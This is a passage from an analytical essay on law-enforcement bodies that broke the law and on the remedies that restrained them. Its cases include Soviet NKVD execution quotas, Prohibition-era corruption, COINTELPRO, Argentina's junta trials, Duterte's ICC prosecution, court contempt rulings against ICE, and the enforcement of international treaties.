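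Article 127 of the constitution still required the NKVD to get a procurator's approval for each arrest. On 7 August 1937 Andrei Vyshinskii, the Procurator of the USSR, told his regional procurators that legal procedure and prior approval of arrests "are not demanded". The constitution protected procurators from local pressure but not from Vyshinskii, so he could disable its main safeguard with one instruction.

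NKVD Order No. 00447 (English translation in Orton, 2023) allowed regional chiefs to reduce their quotas freely but required them to ask Moscow before exceeding them. Although this rule favoured restraint on paper, Moscow received many requests for higher quotas. In the chapter *The Great Terror*, Gregory explains that regional leaders feared that not asking for more would look like inertia, or even like the action of a class enemy.

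The original quota for Omsk province was 1,000 executions. Moscow raised it, but by December the troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, 50 more than the new quota allowed, and the local NKVD chief asked Moscow to approve the extra 50. In February 1938 the Gorky region telegraphed Stalin to report that it had sentenced the 9,600 people in its quota and to ask for 3,000 more executions. The telegram is reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016).

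By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death, about five times the original quota for executions. The total comes to more than 1,600 sentences a day, or about 25 a day for each of the 64 republics and provinces on the list, which is too many for any panel to have examined seriously.

The NKVD's freedom from the courts seems to have mattered more than its quotas. It set no quotas for its parallel operations against Poles, Germans and other national groups, yet about 74 percent of the sentences in those operations were death sentences, compared with 50 percent under Order 00447, which did set quotas. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differed. Quotas put pressure on cautious officials, but they also allowed Moscow to limit eager ones.

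Jansen and Petrov find that the NKVD was strictly subordinate to the party leadership and that most regions kept to the quotas Moscow had approved. According to the Hoover Institution, Stalin ended the terror by telegram on 17 November 1938 and blamed mavericks in the NKVD. Ezhov was executed in 1940. The security police had broken the constitution on Stalin's orders, and he later chose which of them to punish.

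Each troika resembled Hurwicz's ring of guards, with three officials from three institutions who could watch one another, but all three depended on Moscow for their jobs and, in 1937, for their lives. According to one second-hand account, the NKVD chief in Omsk protested against the quotas at a meeting in July and left it under arrest. Jansen and Petrov point out that the dates do not fit. The Omsk chief lost his post on 23 July but was arrested no earlier than 10 August, and on 21 July he had telegraphed his deputy to prepare for the operation. Another regional chief testified that those at the meeting tried to outdo one another with reports of huge numbers, but he was under investigation at the time, so his account is also hard to rely on.

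### The United States: abuses that everybody tolerated

A democracy with independent courts did much better than this, but it still had serious problems. In 1920 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol and created a federal force to enforce the ban. By June 1930 the force had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one for every eleven appointments. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft, perjury and breaking the alcohol ban. These figures come from the Wickersham Commission's *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, part of a study of crime and policing that President Herbert Hoover ordered in 1929. The commission warned that they included only the cases that had been discovered.

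Becker and Stigler's calculation suggests why bribes were hard to refuse. Most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920, and turnover in the enforcement branch averaged about 40 percent a year over the decade. An agent on $1,800 who expected to stay two and a half years would lose at most $4,500 in pay if dismissed. If the chance of discovery was 10 percent, any bribe above $450 was profitable, ignoring the risk of prosecution.

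In 1927 Congress began requiring agents to pass the examinations that other federal employees took, and 59 percent of those who took them failed. Dismissals for cause then fell from 197 in 1928 to 85 in 1930, even though the service grew. Better agents are a likely reason, but weaker detection would have produced the same figures.

The Wickersham Commission, officially the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, also investigated the ordinary police. Its *Report on Lawlessness in Law Enforcement* (1931) examined the "third degree", the practice of inflicting physical or mental suffering to obtain information about a crime. The Constitution protected suspects from having to testify against themselves, and courts rejected forced confessions, but the commission's three consultants, all lawyers, found the practice widespread. Police questioned prisoners for hours on end, threatened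 them, beat them and kept them from lawyers and magistrates. Some places had "incommunicado cells" for holding people out of contact with anyone.

The consultants studied appeal court judgments, which they considered the most reliable evidence, and sent investigators to 15 cities. They found little sign of the third degree among federal officials, so the problem was mainly with local police and detectives. They did not blame it on Prohibition, and they could not tell whether it was becoming more or less common across the country. Papers Past's *Third Degree* shows that some police leaders sharply disputed the findings. But denials were to be expected because the practice was illegal and secret, and some officials used "third degree" only for physical violence.

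The police could break the law, even though no decree had released them from it, because the people who might have stopped them mostly did not try. Victims feared retaliation, crime reporters relied on the police for stories, and some prosecutors took part. An appeal court could overturn a conviction based on a forced confession, but that alone did not punish the officer. The consultants asked 97 state and local bar associations whether they had investigated lawbreaking by officials. Forty-three never replied, and almost none of the others reported an investigation.

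Monte Lemann, a member of the commission, thought the remedy would have to come mainly from public opinion, since "no new laws could make them more illegal than they are". *The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's Report on Lawlessness* (Bradsher, 2021) calls the commission's report the first systematic investigation of police misconduct in the country and a catalyst for reform. The government had its own police investigated and published the results, which is very different from making police orders top secret.

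### Russia: when everyone is guilty of something

A government can also misuse enforcement even when its officials apply valid laws to people who broke them. *Unwritten rules* (Ledeneva, 2001) describes how this worked in post-communist Russia. Before a tax reform, a business's taxes could total more than 100 percent of its revenue, so a company that paid them all could not survive. Regional rules often contradicted federal ones, so a business might have to break one government's rules to obey the other's. Federal prosecutors counted 3,273 illegal acts by regional governments in six months.

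The authorities could not prosecute everybody, so they picked a few people for reasons that had nothing to do with the law, while the threat hung over everyone. Ledeneva calls this "suspended punishment." Officials could start in many ways, including by sending fire inspectors, the sanitation department or the tax police.

Since nearly all companies evaded tax, the chance of punishment, p in Becker's terms, came to depend mostly on whether a company had annoyed somebody powerful. The legal fines and prison terms therefore did little to deter tax evasion but could strongly deter disloyalty.

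Ledeneva's main example compares how the authorities treated two very rich businessmen. In 2000 they made Vladimir Gusinskii, who owned news media, the first target of a campaign against such "oligarchs". Meanwhile they let Roman Abramovich complete a merger that gave his group three-quarters of Russia's aluminium production, and he later became a regional governor. Two cases cannot prove a pattern, and Gusinskii's offences could have been worse, but observers in Moscow also noticed that corruption investigations almost always involved known opponents of the Kremlin.

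Most people thought they knew why the authorities had prosecuted the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In *A Game with Unknown Rules*, the journalist Maxim Trudolyubov (2018) observes that two later cases, from 2017, against the theatre director Kirill Serebrennikov and the former economics minister Alexei Ulyukayev, were much harder to interpret and made a deep impression on the Russian elite. If members of the elite cannot tell which unwritten rule somebody broke, they have reason to be careful about everything.

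Convictions are a poor measure of this kind of abuse because it mostly affects people who are never charged. The abuse also discourages objections, since a businessman who complains about someone else's prosecution draws attention to his own tax returns. Officials have little reason to want better compliance. openDemocracy's *Switch on, switch off* argues that Russian agencies, including the traffic police, treat violations as negotiable and punish those that no one has approved.

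Barsukova and Ledeneva (2018) point out in *Concluding remarks to Volume 2* that informal practices exist in all countries. Police everywhere choose which speeding drivers to stop, but a driver can avoid being stopped for speeding by slowing down. The Russian system was unusual in that a business could not make itself safe by obeying the law.

### Decree, quota, tolerated abuse and universal guilt

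Someone who read only the published laws would have noticed the problem in Germany, where the Gestapo's exemption was in a statute, but not in the Soviet constitution or the American Bill of Rights. It would have been hardest to see in Russia, where each prosecution could look correct until it was compared with the cases of people left alone.

The four cases therefore needed different remedies. Repealing the Gestapo law would have removed a legal barrier in Germany, but American police, as Lemann saw, were already breaking good laws. Russia needed taxes that an honest business could afford to pay. In the Soviet Union, even a perfect statute would have been useless while one man could tell every procurator to ignore it.

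In all four countries, many of those best placed to object depended on the police or on the people who directed the police. Appeal courts in the United States were an important exception. They repeatedly overturned convictions and recorded the abuses in public judgments, which gave the Wickersham consultants their best evidence.

### Does more capacity make things worse?

Earlier cases, such as Southern Water, involved enforcers with too little capacity. Among police and security services, more capacity often increased the harm. The Soviet leadership gave the NKVD 75 million rubles for Order 00447, a third of it for rail fares to the camps. According to Gregory, the NKVD found its victims with extensive card files drawn from internal passports, criminal records and lists of people expelled from the party. Good records, trained staff and reliable transport, which any regulator would want,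 made it possible to sentence three-quarters of a million people in 15 months. The wish to kill them had other causes, but a security service with poor files and few trains could not have acted on it so quickly.

The Prohibition force is a counterexample. Its enforcement staff grew from 1,512 in 1920 to 2,836 in 1930, while dismissals for misconduct fell towards the end of the decade. During those years Congress had made it harder to appoint unqualified agents, and courts and newspapers could still criticize the service. So adding capacity is dangerous mainly when nobody independent can check the enforcer.

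A weak police force can also leave people unsafe. Robbery seems to have risen sharply in Denmark when the Germans disbanded its police. In 1990s Russia, where the state enforced contracts and protected people poorly, Ledeneva describes how private protection firms, often staffed by former security officers, took over much of this work, sometimes using unlawful methods. A business that cannot rely on the courts may have to pay one of these firms, and its rivals then need protection too.

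Governments have justified abuse by arguing that enforcement was too weak. The preamble to Order 00447, in Ezhov (1937), *Mass Repressions*, says that an inadequate struggle against criminals had let them carry on their activity. The problem was probably real. In April 1937 Ezhov had told Stalin that the camps released more than 60,000 people a month and that the NKVD found jobs for at most 7,000 of them. He mostly proposed finding work for former prisoners then, along with up to three more years in the camps for those who had not reformed. By August the NKVD was preparing to shoot people from the same groups, so the crime problem alone cannot explain why it turned to shooting.

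Russia's private protection firms served whoever paid them, so they had the same fault as a captured police force and do not show that weak states can do without independent enforcers. The state's own enforcers were often no more independent. Ledeneva reports that regional governors dominated the local prosecutors, courts and police. Russia was short of both capacity and independence, and giving these agencies more staff and money without changing who controlled them would mainly have made the governors stronger.

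## What has brought lawbreaking enforcers under control

Legislatures, courts and prosecutors have sometimes restrained agencies that had broken the law for years. They rarely acted quickly, and the restraint did not always last.

### A burglary, a committee and a secret court

From 1956 to 1971 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran secret programs, known together as COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. The targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan and civil rights organizations. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired.

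The executive branch built up the FBI's domestic intelligence work on its own initiative from 1936, and Congress made no substantial inquiry into it for almost forty years, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The first proof came from a burglary on March 8, 1971, when eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One document included the word COINTELPRO, the name of a group of secret FBI programs, but didn't explain it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programs the next month, and a television reporter, Carl Stern, later sued for the documents that explained them.

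In January 1975, after newspapers also reported that the CIA was spying on Americans, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. It had several advantages. Senators controlled the agencies' budgets and could demand documents, Hoover was dead, and President Nixon had resigned. In *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the committee found that the agencies had investigated many people whom nobody suspected of a crime. It blamed senior officials most, for failing to ensure that their agencies obeyed the law. Some officials had knowingly disregarded the law because they thought it did not apply to national security programs, according to passages quoted in Dyson (2013), *time future contained in time past*.

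The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act made it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance without legal authority and set up a special court to grant warrants in national security cases. The chief justice chooses the court's members from sitting federal judges, so the agencies cannot appoint or dismiss them. But the court meets in secret, usually hears only the government's side, and gets most of its information from the agencies.

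An agency could also act without asking for a warrant. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. The administration argued that the president's wartime powers made this legal. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Nobody was prosecuted for the surveillance, and in 2008 Congress legalized a broad form of warrantless surveillance and protected the telephone companies that had helped with the earlier program from lawsuits. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 in one case, but an appeals court overturned the judgment because the government was immune from that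 kind of lawsuit.

The 2008 law, known as Section 702, lets the agencies target foreigners abroad. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the collection for an American's name. According to a surveillance court ruling published in 2023, the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. By then the FBI had tightened its rules and changed its software so that staff had to choose to search this data instead of searching it by default. Official statistics show that its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023.

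Surveillance outside the rules did return, but it was much less harmful than COINTELPRO, in which agents had set out to ruin people's lives. The reforms also changed who discovered the problem. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, whereas government reviewers counted the later improper searches and a court made the FBI account for them. The warrantless program of 2001 falls in between, because the new court and committees existed but the public learned of it from a newspaper.

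### Argentina's generals

A military junta took power in Argentina in 1976, and its forces abducted, tortured and killed thousands of people. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, the armed forces were too discredited to keep governing. They gave themselves an amnesty and allowed an election.

The new president, Raúl Alfonsín, had the amnesty annulled and ordered the prosecution of nine former commanders. A government commission collected testimony from survivors and relatives and documented nearly 9,000 disappearances. Alfonsín first let a military court handle the case, but it found nothing wrong with the commanders' orders, so a civilian court took over. In 1985 that court heard more than 800 witnesses and convicted five of the nine, sentencing two to life in prison. Alfonsín later wrote that the aim was mainly prevention rather than punishment.

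The army no longer held office, but it still had its weapons. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the government retreated from prosecutions. A 1986 law set a deadline for new cases, which unintentionally increased the number of claims. After officers mutinied in 1987, a second law protected lower-ranking soldiers who had followed orders. Further measures in 1989 and 1990 extended protection to more of the military and then to the junta leaders.

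Victims' relatives kept some cases going, including those over babies stolen from prisoners, a crime the amnesties did not cover. Argentina's Congress annulled the two amnesty laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. By 2008, more than 212 human rights cases were in progress and 330 of the accused were in custody. By then the officers were old and the army no longer threatened the government.

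*Truth commissions, trials*, a comparison of around 30 mostly Latin American and African countries, finds that new governments are more likely to choose trials when the outgoing regime is weaker. That fits Argentina in both periods. This pattern also makes the effect of trials hard to measure, because an army too weak to prevent trials may also be too weak to go on killing people.

### Do prosecutions reduce later repression?

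Kim and Sikkink (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, tried to measure how far prosecutions deter repression in 100 countries that went through a political transition, such as the end of a dictatorship. They used the US State Department's yearly human rights reports to record whether a country prosecuted any state agent for abuses in a given year. Between 1980 and 2004, 48 countries did so at least once. Kim and Sikkink then related these prosecutions to a repression score from 0 to 8, based on killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment, while allowing for factors such as democracy, war, wealth and population.

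Countries that prosecuted had repression scores about 0.16 points lower at first and 0.32 points lower after five years. The effect grows because one year's repression strongly influences the next year's. When a country goes from no years with prosecutions to 20, its score immediately falls by 0.34 points. The estimates imply that about 56 percent of any change carries over into the following year, so the total fall approaches 0.34 / (1 − 0.56), or nearly 0.8 points. By comparison, moving from the harshest dictatorship to the fullest democracy lowers the score by 1.12 points.

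The measure is crude because a country gets the same mark for a year in which it tries one prison guard as for a year in which it tries hundreds of officers. Opinio Juris' *Slowing Down “The Justice Cascade”* (2011) reports that the law professor Jeremy Rabkin attacked the choice of data and the counting method in Sikkink's later book on the subject.

Kim and Sikkink also tried to allow for the possibility that repression itself affects whether a country holds trials, and the result held up. In a follow-up, Dancy and colleagues, including Sikkink, studied 111 democratic transitions. They gave more weight to comparisons between countries that were similar in their past abuses, the independence of their courts, how the old regime ended and how often their neighbors prosecuted. Prosecutions were still associated with less killing and torture, and guilty verdicts had a larger effect than prosecutions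 in general. They found little evidence that trials set off mass violence, as critics had feared. This kind of matching cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference, such as how much the army feared the public, explains the results.

Amnesties did not reduce killing or torture in this study, but they were associated with greater freedom of speech, assembly and similar rights. *The Justice Balance* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010), by three of the same researchers, had argued that trials and amnesties improve human rights when countries combine them. The newer data offered little evidence that either made the other work better.

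Punishment may be only part of the explanation. Kim and Sikkink found that truth commissions, which investigate abuses but cannot punish anyone, also lowered the repression score, by 0.19 points at first. They concluded that publicly condemning abuse has an effect apart from punishment. This part of their result looks weaker, because Mendeloff, a political scientist critical of Sikkink's conclusions, cites other cross-national studies in which truth commissions had no effect or a harmful one.

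All of these results concern countries where the old regime had already gone. Hollyer (2011) accepts Sikkink's findings for new democracies, but argues in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Distinguishing Between Nascent Democracies and Autocracies* that a dictator who expects a trial after leaving office has a reason to stay. In *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011) set out to test this by asking whether dictators stay in power longer when neighboring countries hold trials. In their 2015 article, they found this effect in dictatorships built around one person, but not in others. So the threat of prosecution may do the most good after a transition and some harm before one.

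### Rodrigo Duterte in The Hague

Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, led a campaign against illegal drugs in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. The national police publicly reported more than 6,000 deaths, while human rights groups estimated up to 30,000, according to the Associated Press's *ICC trial for ex-Philippine President Duterte to start in November* (2026).

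The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity when their own countries fail to. Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the court's treaty, effective March 2019, but the court holds that it can still try crimes committed before that date. The court has no police, so Duterte was fairly safe from arrest as long as he or an ally governed.

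His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., was at first such an ally. He had run alongside Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice president, and had said his government would not help the court. The two families then fell out. On March 11, 2025, Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport, and he was on a plane to The Hague that night, as MindaNews' *Duterte’s trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026* (2026) reports. Duterte's lawyer objected that the authorities had bypassed due process because the court had made no formal extradition request, according to NZ Herald's *Duterte charged with crimes against humanity at international court*.

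The judges confirmed the charges in April 2026 and ruled in September that Duterte, who is 81, was fit to stand trial. The trial opened on November 30. Prosecutors charge him over 85 murders and two attempted murders between 2011, when he was mayor of Davao City, and 2018, and plan to call 100 witnesses. He denies the charges, and his lawyers argue that there was no policy of murder. Head Topics' *Rodrigo Duterte trial opens at ICC over 85 murders in drug war* (2026) reports these details and lists four serving leaders wanted by the court, among them Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu. None of the four has a government above him that wants to hand him over. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court and urged its members to leave.

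Even a government that is willing to arrest a suspect may fail to do so. In May 2026 the court unsealed a warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, who ran the national police during the campaign and later became a senator. He went into hiding after a standoff in the Senate building in which shots were fired, and the government promised to hand him over once it found him.

The judges in The Hague do not depend on anyone in Manila, so they can judge Duterte independently. But the decision to arrest him came out of a political quarrel between the Marcos and Duterte families. If the families had stayed on good terms, the same evidence would probably not have led to his arrest.

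### Court orders against a sitting executive

In the United States, a judge who finds that somebody disobeyed a clear order can hold that person in contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to make people comply, for example by fining them daily or jailing them until they obey, or to make them compensate whoever they harmed. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and needs a prosecutor. The judge normally asks the Justice Department first and can appoint another lawyer if it refuses. The president can pardon a person convicted of criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff.

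A judge who orders an official jailed relies on the US marshals to do it. The marshals must by law carry out the courts' orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, and the president appoints the marshal for each district. This arrangement dates from 1789 and reflects the idea that courts decide cases while the executive carries out the law. Alexander Hamilton, defending the new constitution in 1788, argued that the courts would be the least dangerous branch because they would need the executive's help even to enforce their judgments. If an attorney general told the marshals not to arrest an official, a judge might appoint somebody else to do it, but this is largely untested against a federal government determined to resist.

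Immigration cases have recently given judges many reasons to consider these powers. People whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains for deportation can petition a federal court for release. Such petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* (2026). In January 2026, Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 orders that ICE had apparently failed to follow in 74 cases since the start of the month, as Woodward (2026) reports in *Judges are struggling to hold ICE accountable for dozens of violations*. A corrected list in February had 210 violations in 143 cases. On Long Island, Judge Gary Brown found that the government had also given his court false evidence, according to Law & Crime's *Trump-appointed judge rebukes ICE, threatens contempt for 'transgressions'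 in 'disturbing' case*.

The threat of contempt often helped the individual detainee. Schiltz ordered ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in court because the agency had neither released a man nor given him a bail hearing. ICE then freed the man, and Schiltz canceled the contempt hearing (Morley, 2026, *Judge Drops ICE Contempt Hearing, Gives Stark Warning*).

Actual findings of contempt came later and carried small penalties. In August 2026 Judge John deGravelles in Louisiana held Vernon Liggins personally in contempt, apparently a first for an ICE leader. Liggins had sent ten agents to detain a man in Maryland even though he knew that court orders protected the man. Government lawyers admitted the violation but said it did not warrant contempt. The judge ordered ICE to pay the man's legal fees and $180 for his lost time, according to The Lens' *Louisiana judge holds ICE official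 in contempt* (2026).

After a court ordered Ramon Quintero Alvarez's release, officers in Colorado let him walk out through the lobby of a detention center and arrested him again outside. An ICE official testified that the instruction came from superiors and that she thought the brief release satisfied the order. Court filings identified 18 such rearrests in the state. On November 18, Judge Charlotte Sweeney held the official and the government in civil contempt, but she imposed no fine because ICE's acting local director had sworn that he had stopped the practice (International Business Times UK, *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man*, 2026).

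The administration has attacked many of the rulings against it as the work of "activist" judges, which is not a convincing description of Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee, or Brown, a Trump appointee. The officials have better arguments in particular cases. In Texas, ICE deported a man to Honduras despite an order by Judge Jason Pulliam, another Trump appointee. Government lawyers said immigration officials thought they could deport him once an appeals board had ruled against him. On December 2 Pulliam called that explanation "weak and self-serving" and wrote that violations nationwide had reached "a nearly unimaginable level". But he accepted that the officials had not meant to defy him, and he declined to pursue contempt.

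When petitions rise a hundredfold in a year, many violations are probably mistakes by overloaded staff, although the government created much of the workload by detaining so many people. Rearresting someone outside the lobby on a superior's instructions is harder to blame on a backlog.

Courts have made the least progress against senior officials. On March 15, 2025, Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around two planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but the planes flew on. A month later he found probable cause for criminal contempt, but appeals panels dominated by two Trump appointees stopped his inquiry four times in a year, according to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry into Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

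The last of these rulings, in April 2026, held mainly that the inquiry intruded on national security decisions and that Boasberg's order had not clearly barred the government from handing the men over to El Salvador. The second objection is serious, since nobody should go to prison for doing something an order did not clearly forbid. But Boasberg had demanded at a hearing that the planes turn around, and only his written order left this out. *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* (Cole, 2026) reports a former government lawyer's allegation, which an inquiry could test, that a senior Justice Department official told colleagues the administration intended to ignore court orders.

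The full appeals court took up the case again on September 29, and most of its judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that the government's lawyer argued he should refer Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary who let the flights go on, for contempt without involving anyone else. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts had still not settled whether he could question the witnesses.

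A finding of contempt without a fine may still do some good, because officials and voters all learn at the same time that somebody broke the law. In the coordination game between a ruler and two groups, this shared knowledge made joint resistance possible. In practice, too few people may care about the violation to resist it.

### Federal supervision of local police

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate a local police force for a pattern of illegal conduct and sue the city. Many cases end in a consent decree, an agreement that a federal judge enforces with the help of an outside monitor. The local police chief cannot appoint or dismiss the federal investigators, the judge or the monitor.

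In Chicago in October 2014, a police officer shot a 17-year-old, Laquan McDonald, 16 times. Officers' reports portrayed McDonald as attacking, but video from a police car showed him walking away. The city released the video 13 months later, only after a judge ordered it to. The Justice Department then investigated and found a pattern of unlawful force, but a new administration took office in 2017 and did not pursue a consent decree. Illinois sued instead, and a judge approved a decree in 2019. In Minneapolis too, the city remained bound by an agreement with the state after the Justice Department abandoned its proposed decree in 2025.

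Supervision can harm the people it is meant to protect. In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer (2020) compared crime in cities whose police were investigated with crime in similar cities. After most investigations, homicide and total crime fell. The exceptions were five investigations that each followed a notorious case of police violence, including those in Chicago, Baltimore and Ferguson. Devi and Fryer estimate that these five led to almost 900 additional homicides over two years.

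Their preferred explanation is that the police withdrew. In Chicago, recorded encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90 percent in the month after the investigation began. But around the same time, Chicago officers had to start filling in a much longer form for each stop, which would have reduced stops anyway. Public anger might also have changed policing and crime in those cities without federal investigators. Campbell, who studied a 2011 federal investigation in Seattle, notes that researchers still know little about which police activities reduce crime and which a city could safely cut back.

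The result is awkward because investigations often start with a scandal. It is a reason to investigate earlier, before a video makes an investigation unavoidable, and to watch whether officers stop useful work as well as illegal conduct.

### What the successes share

In each case, someone had evidence the agency could not suppress. The burglars had the FBI's own files, and Argentine survivors could describe where their captors had held them. Detainees in Colorado had lawyers who could go back to a judge within days, which is probably why ICE stopped the rearrests there so soon.

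Evidence led to control only when someone had power over the agency and did not need its support. Usually there was such a person because power had recently changed hands. Argentina's generals had lost a war, Hoover was dead, and Duterte's family had quarreled with the next president. Chicago was different because the federal and state governments had power over its police all along, which may be the easiest arrangement for other countries to copy. National governments have no equivalent authority above them. American judges could free individual detainees while the administration that had detained them was still in office, but they had much more trouble holding the officials in charge accountable.

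These remedies were slow, except where a court was already hearing the prisoner's case. Congress passed its surveillance law 22 years after COINTELPRO began. Argentina convicted its commanders nine years after the coup, but took another 20 years to remove the amnesties. Duterte was arrested more than 13 years after the first killings in the charges against him. The usual delay is presumably longer, because these are cases in which the effort eventually succeeded.

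## Treaties, where no enforcer stands above the parties

Illinois could put Chicago's police under court supervision because the state has authority over the city. No government has that authority over a country that breaks a treaty, so enforcement falls to other countries. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to a higher authority, since it can order sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Governments still make treaties, and they rely on reciprocity, verification, outcasting (denying violators the benefits of cooperation) and, occasionally, force.

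### Four substitutes for a sovereign

Reciprocity means that one party stops keeping its side of a bargain when the other party stops. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, allows a country to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. The threat of reciprocity suits tariffs, because a country that raises them illegally can expect higher tariffs in return. It is useless where retaliation would defeat the purpose of the treaty. As Hathaway and Shapiro point out in *Outcasting* (2011), it would be illogical for a country to kill endangered animals because another country had done so.

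Verification means checking by inspection or measurement that a party does what it says. Without it, nobody can retaliate, because nobody knows about the breach. Some rules are far easier to verify than others. The treaty on pollution from ships limits how much oil a tanker may discharge at sea, but inspectors have always had trouble tracing oil in the water to a particular ship. The treaty also requires tankers to have certain equipment, such as double hulls, which inspectors can check in port.

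Hathaway and Shapiro call shutting violators out "outcasting". Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011) quotes a description of it as having "no jailhouse, no bail bondsmen, no blue helmets". If the WTO's dispute body finds that a member broke the trade rules, the injured member may withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a stronger form of outcasting. Members may trade certain chemicals only with other members, and a violator can lose this right with all of them at once, so nobody has to retaliate by releasing more of the chemicals.

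Outcasting works only on a country that has something to lose. By 2011 Burma was already so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. Outcasting also favors strong countries. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. But Antigua, which bought 58 percent of its imports from the United States and relied on it for regional security, had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. Outcasting by a large coalition can achieve more. Libya eventually handed over the suspects in the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, after the Security Council required every UN member to impose sanctions on it.

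The legal scholar Joshua Kleinfeld accepts that outcasting can be enforcement, but only if a legal rule authorizes the exclusion, as the WTO's rules do. Hathaway and Shapiro suggest that the threat of public scorn enforced the US Supreme Court's order to President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes. In *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* (Kleinfeld, 2011), he replies that unpopularity is not legal enforcement, however much it hurts. He also objects that Hathaway and Shapiro describe outcasting and sort its varieties but do not show how often it makes states comply, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to rely on it.

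Force is the oldest substitute for an independent enforcer. Kelsen, who tried to reduce all law to force, counted wars and reprisals as the sanctions of international law. Critics answer that states enforce rules poorly because they go to war or impose sanctions when it suits them. A world government could act more consistently, but Raponi (2015), in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*, cites the philosopher John Rawls's fear that it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. Raponi would rather strengthen impartial courts and states' acceptance that international law binds them.

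All four methods leave enforcement to the other parties or to bodies they create. A violator usually cannot appoint or dismiss the other parties, so they are independent of it in one sense. But they may trade with it, fear it or be breaking the same treaty.

### Do states comply because treaties ask for little?

The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes are often cited for a similar view, but in *On Compliance* (1993) they deny that anyone could prove it. They ask, for example, how one should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume that states generally tend to comply, and give reasons why this is plausible. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Once a treaty is in force, officials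 follow it routinely, because reassessing the pros and cons of every rule would take too much time. Leaders also generally accept that treaties bind them.

On this account, many breaches come from vague treaty wording or a lack of money and skilled staff. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the restricted chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help, and fining them would not have produced the data. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, where police tolerate drivers who go slightly too fast and the aim is to keep violations within acceptable bounds.

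They apply this even to nuclear arms. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defenses allowed such radars only at the edge of its territory. The United States objected for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had also made further arms agreements depend on the outcome. That is a form of outcasting, so the case involved more than patient management.

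Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this tells us much. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose what they sign, and they rarely negotiate treaties they expect everyone to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

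Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a treaty is worth b a year to each side, and a cheater gains an extra x before the other side notices and stops cooperating for n years. If a benefit next year is worth 0.95 of the same benefit now, cheating does not pay as long as

x ≤ b(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

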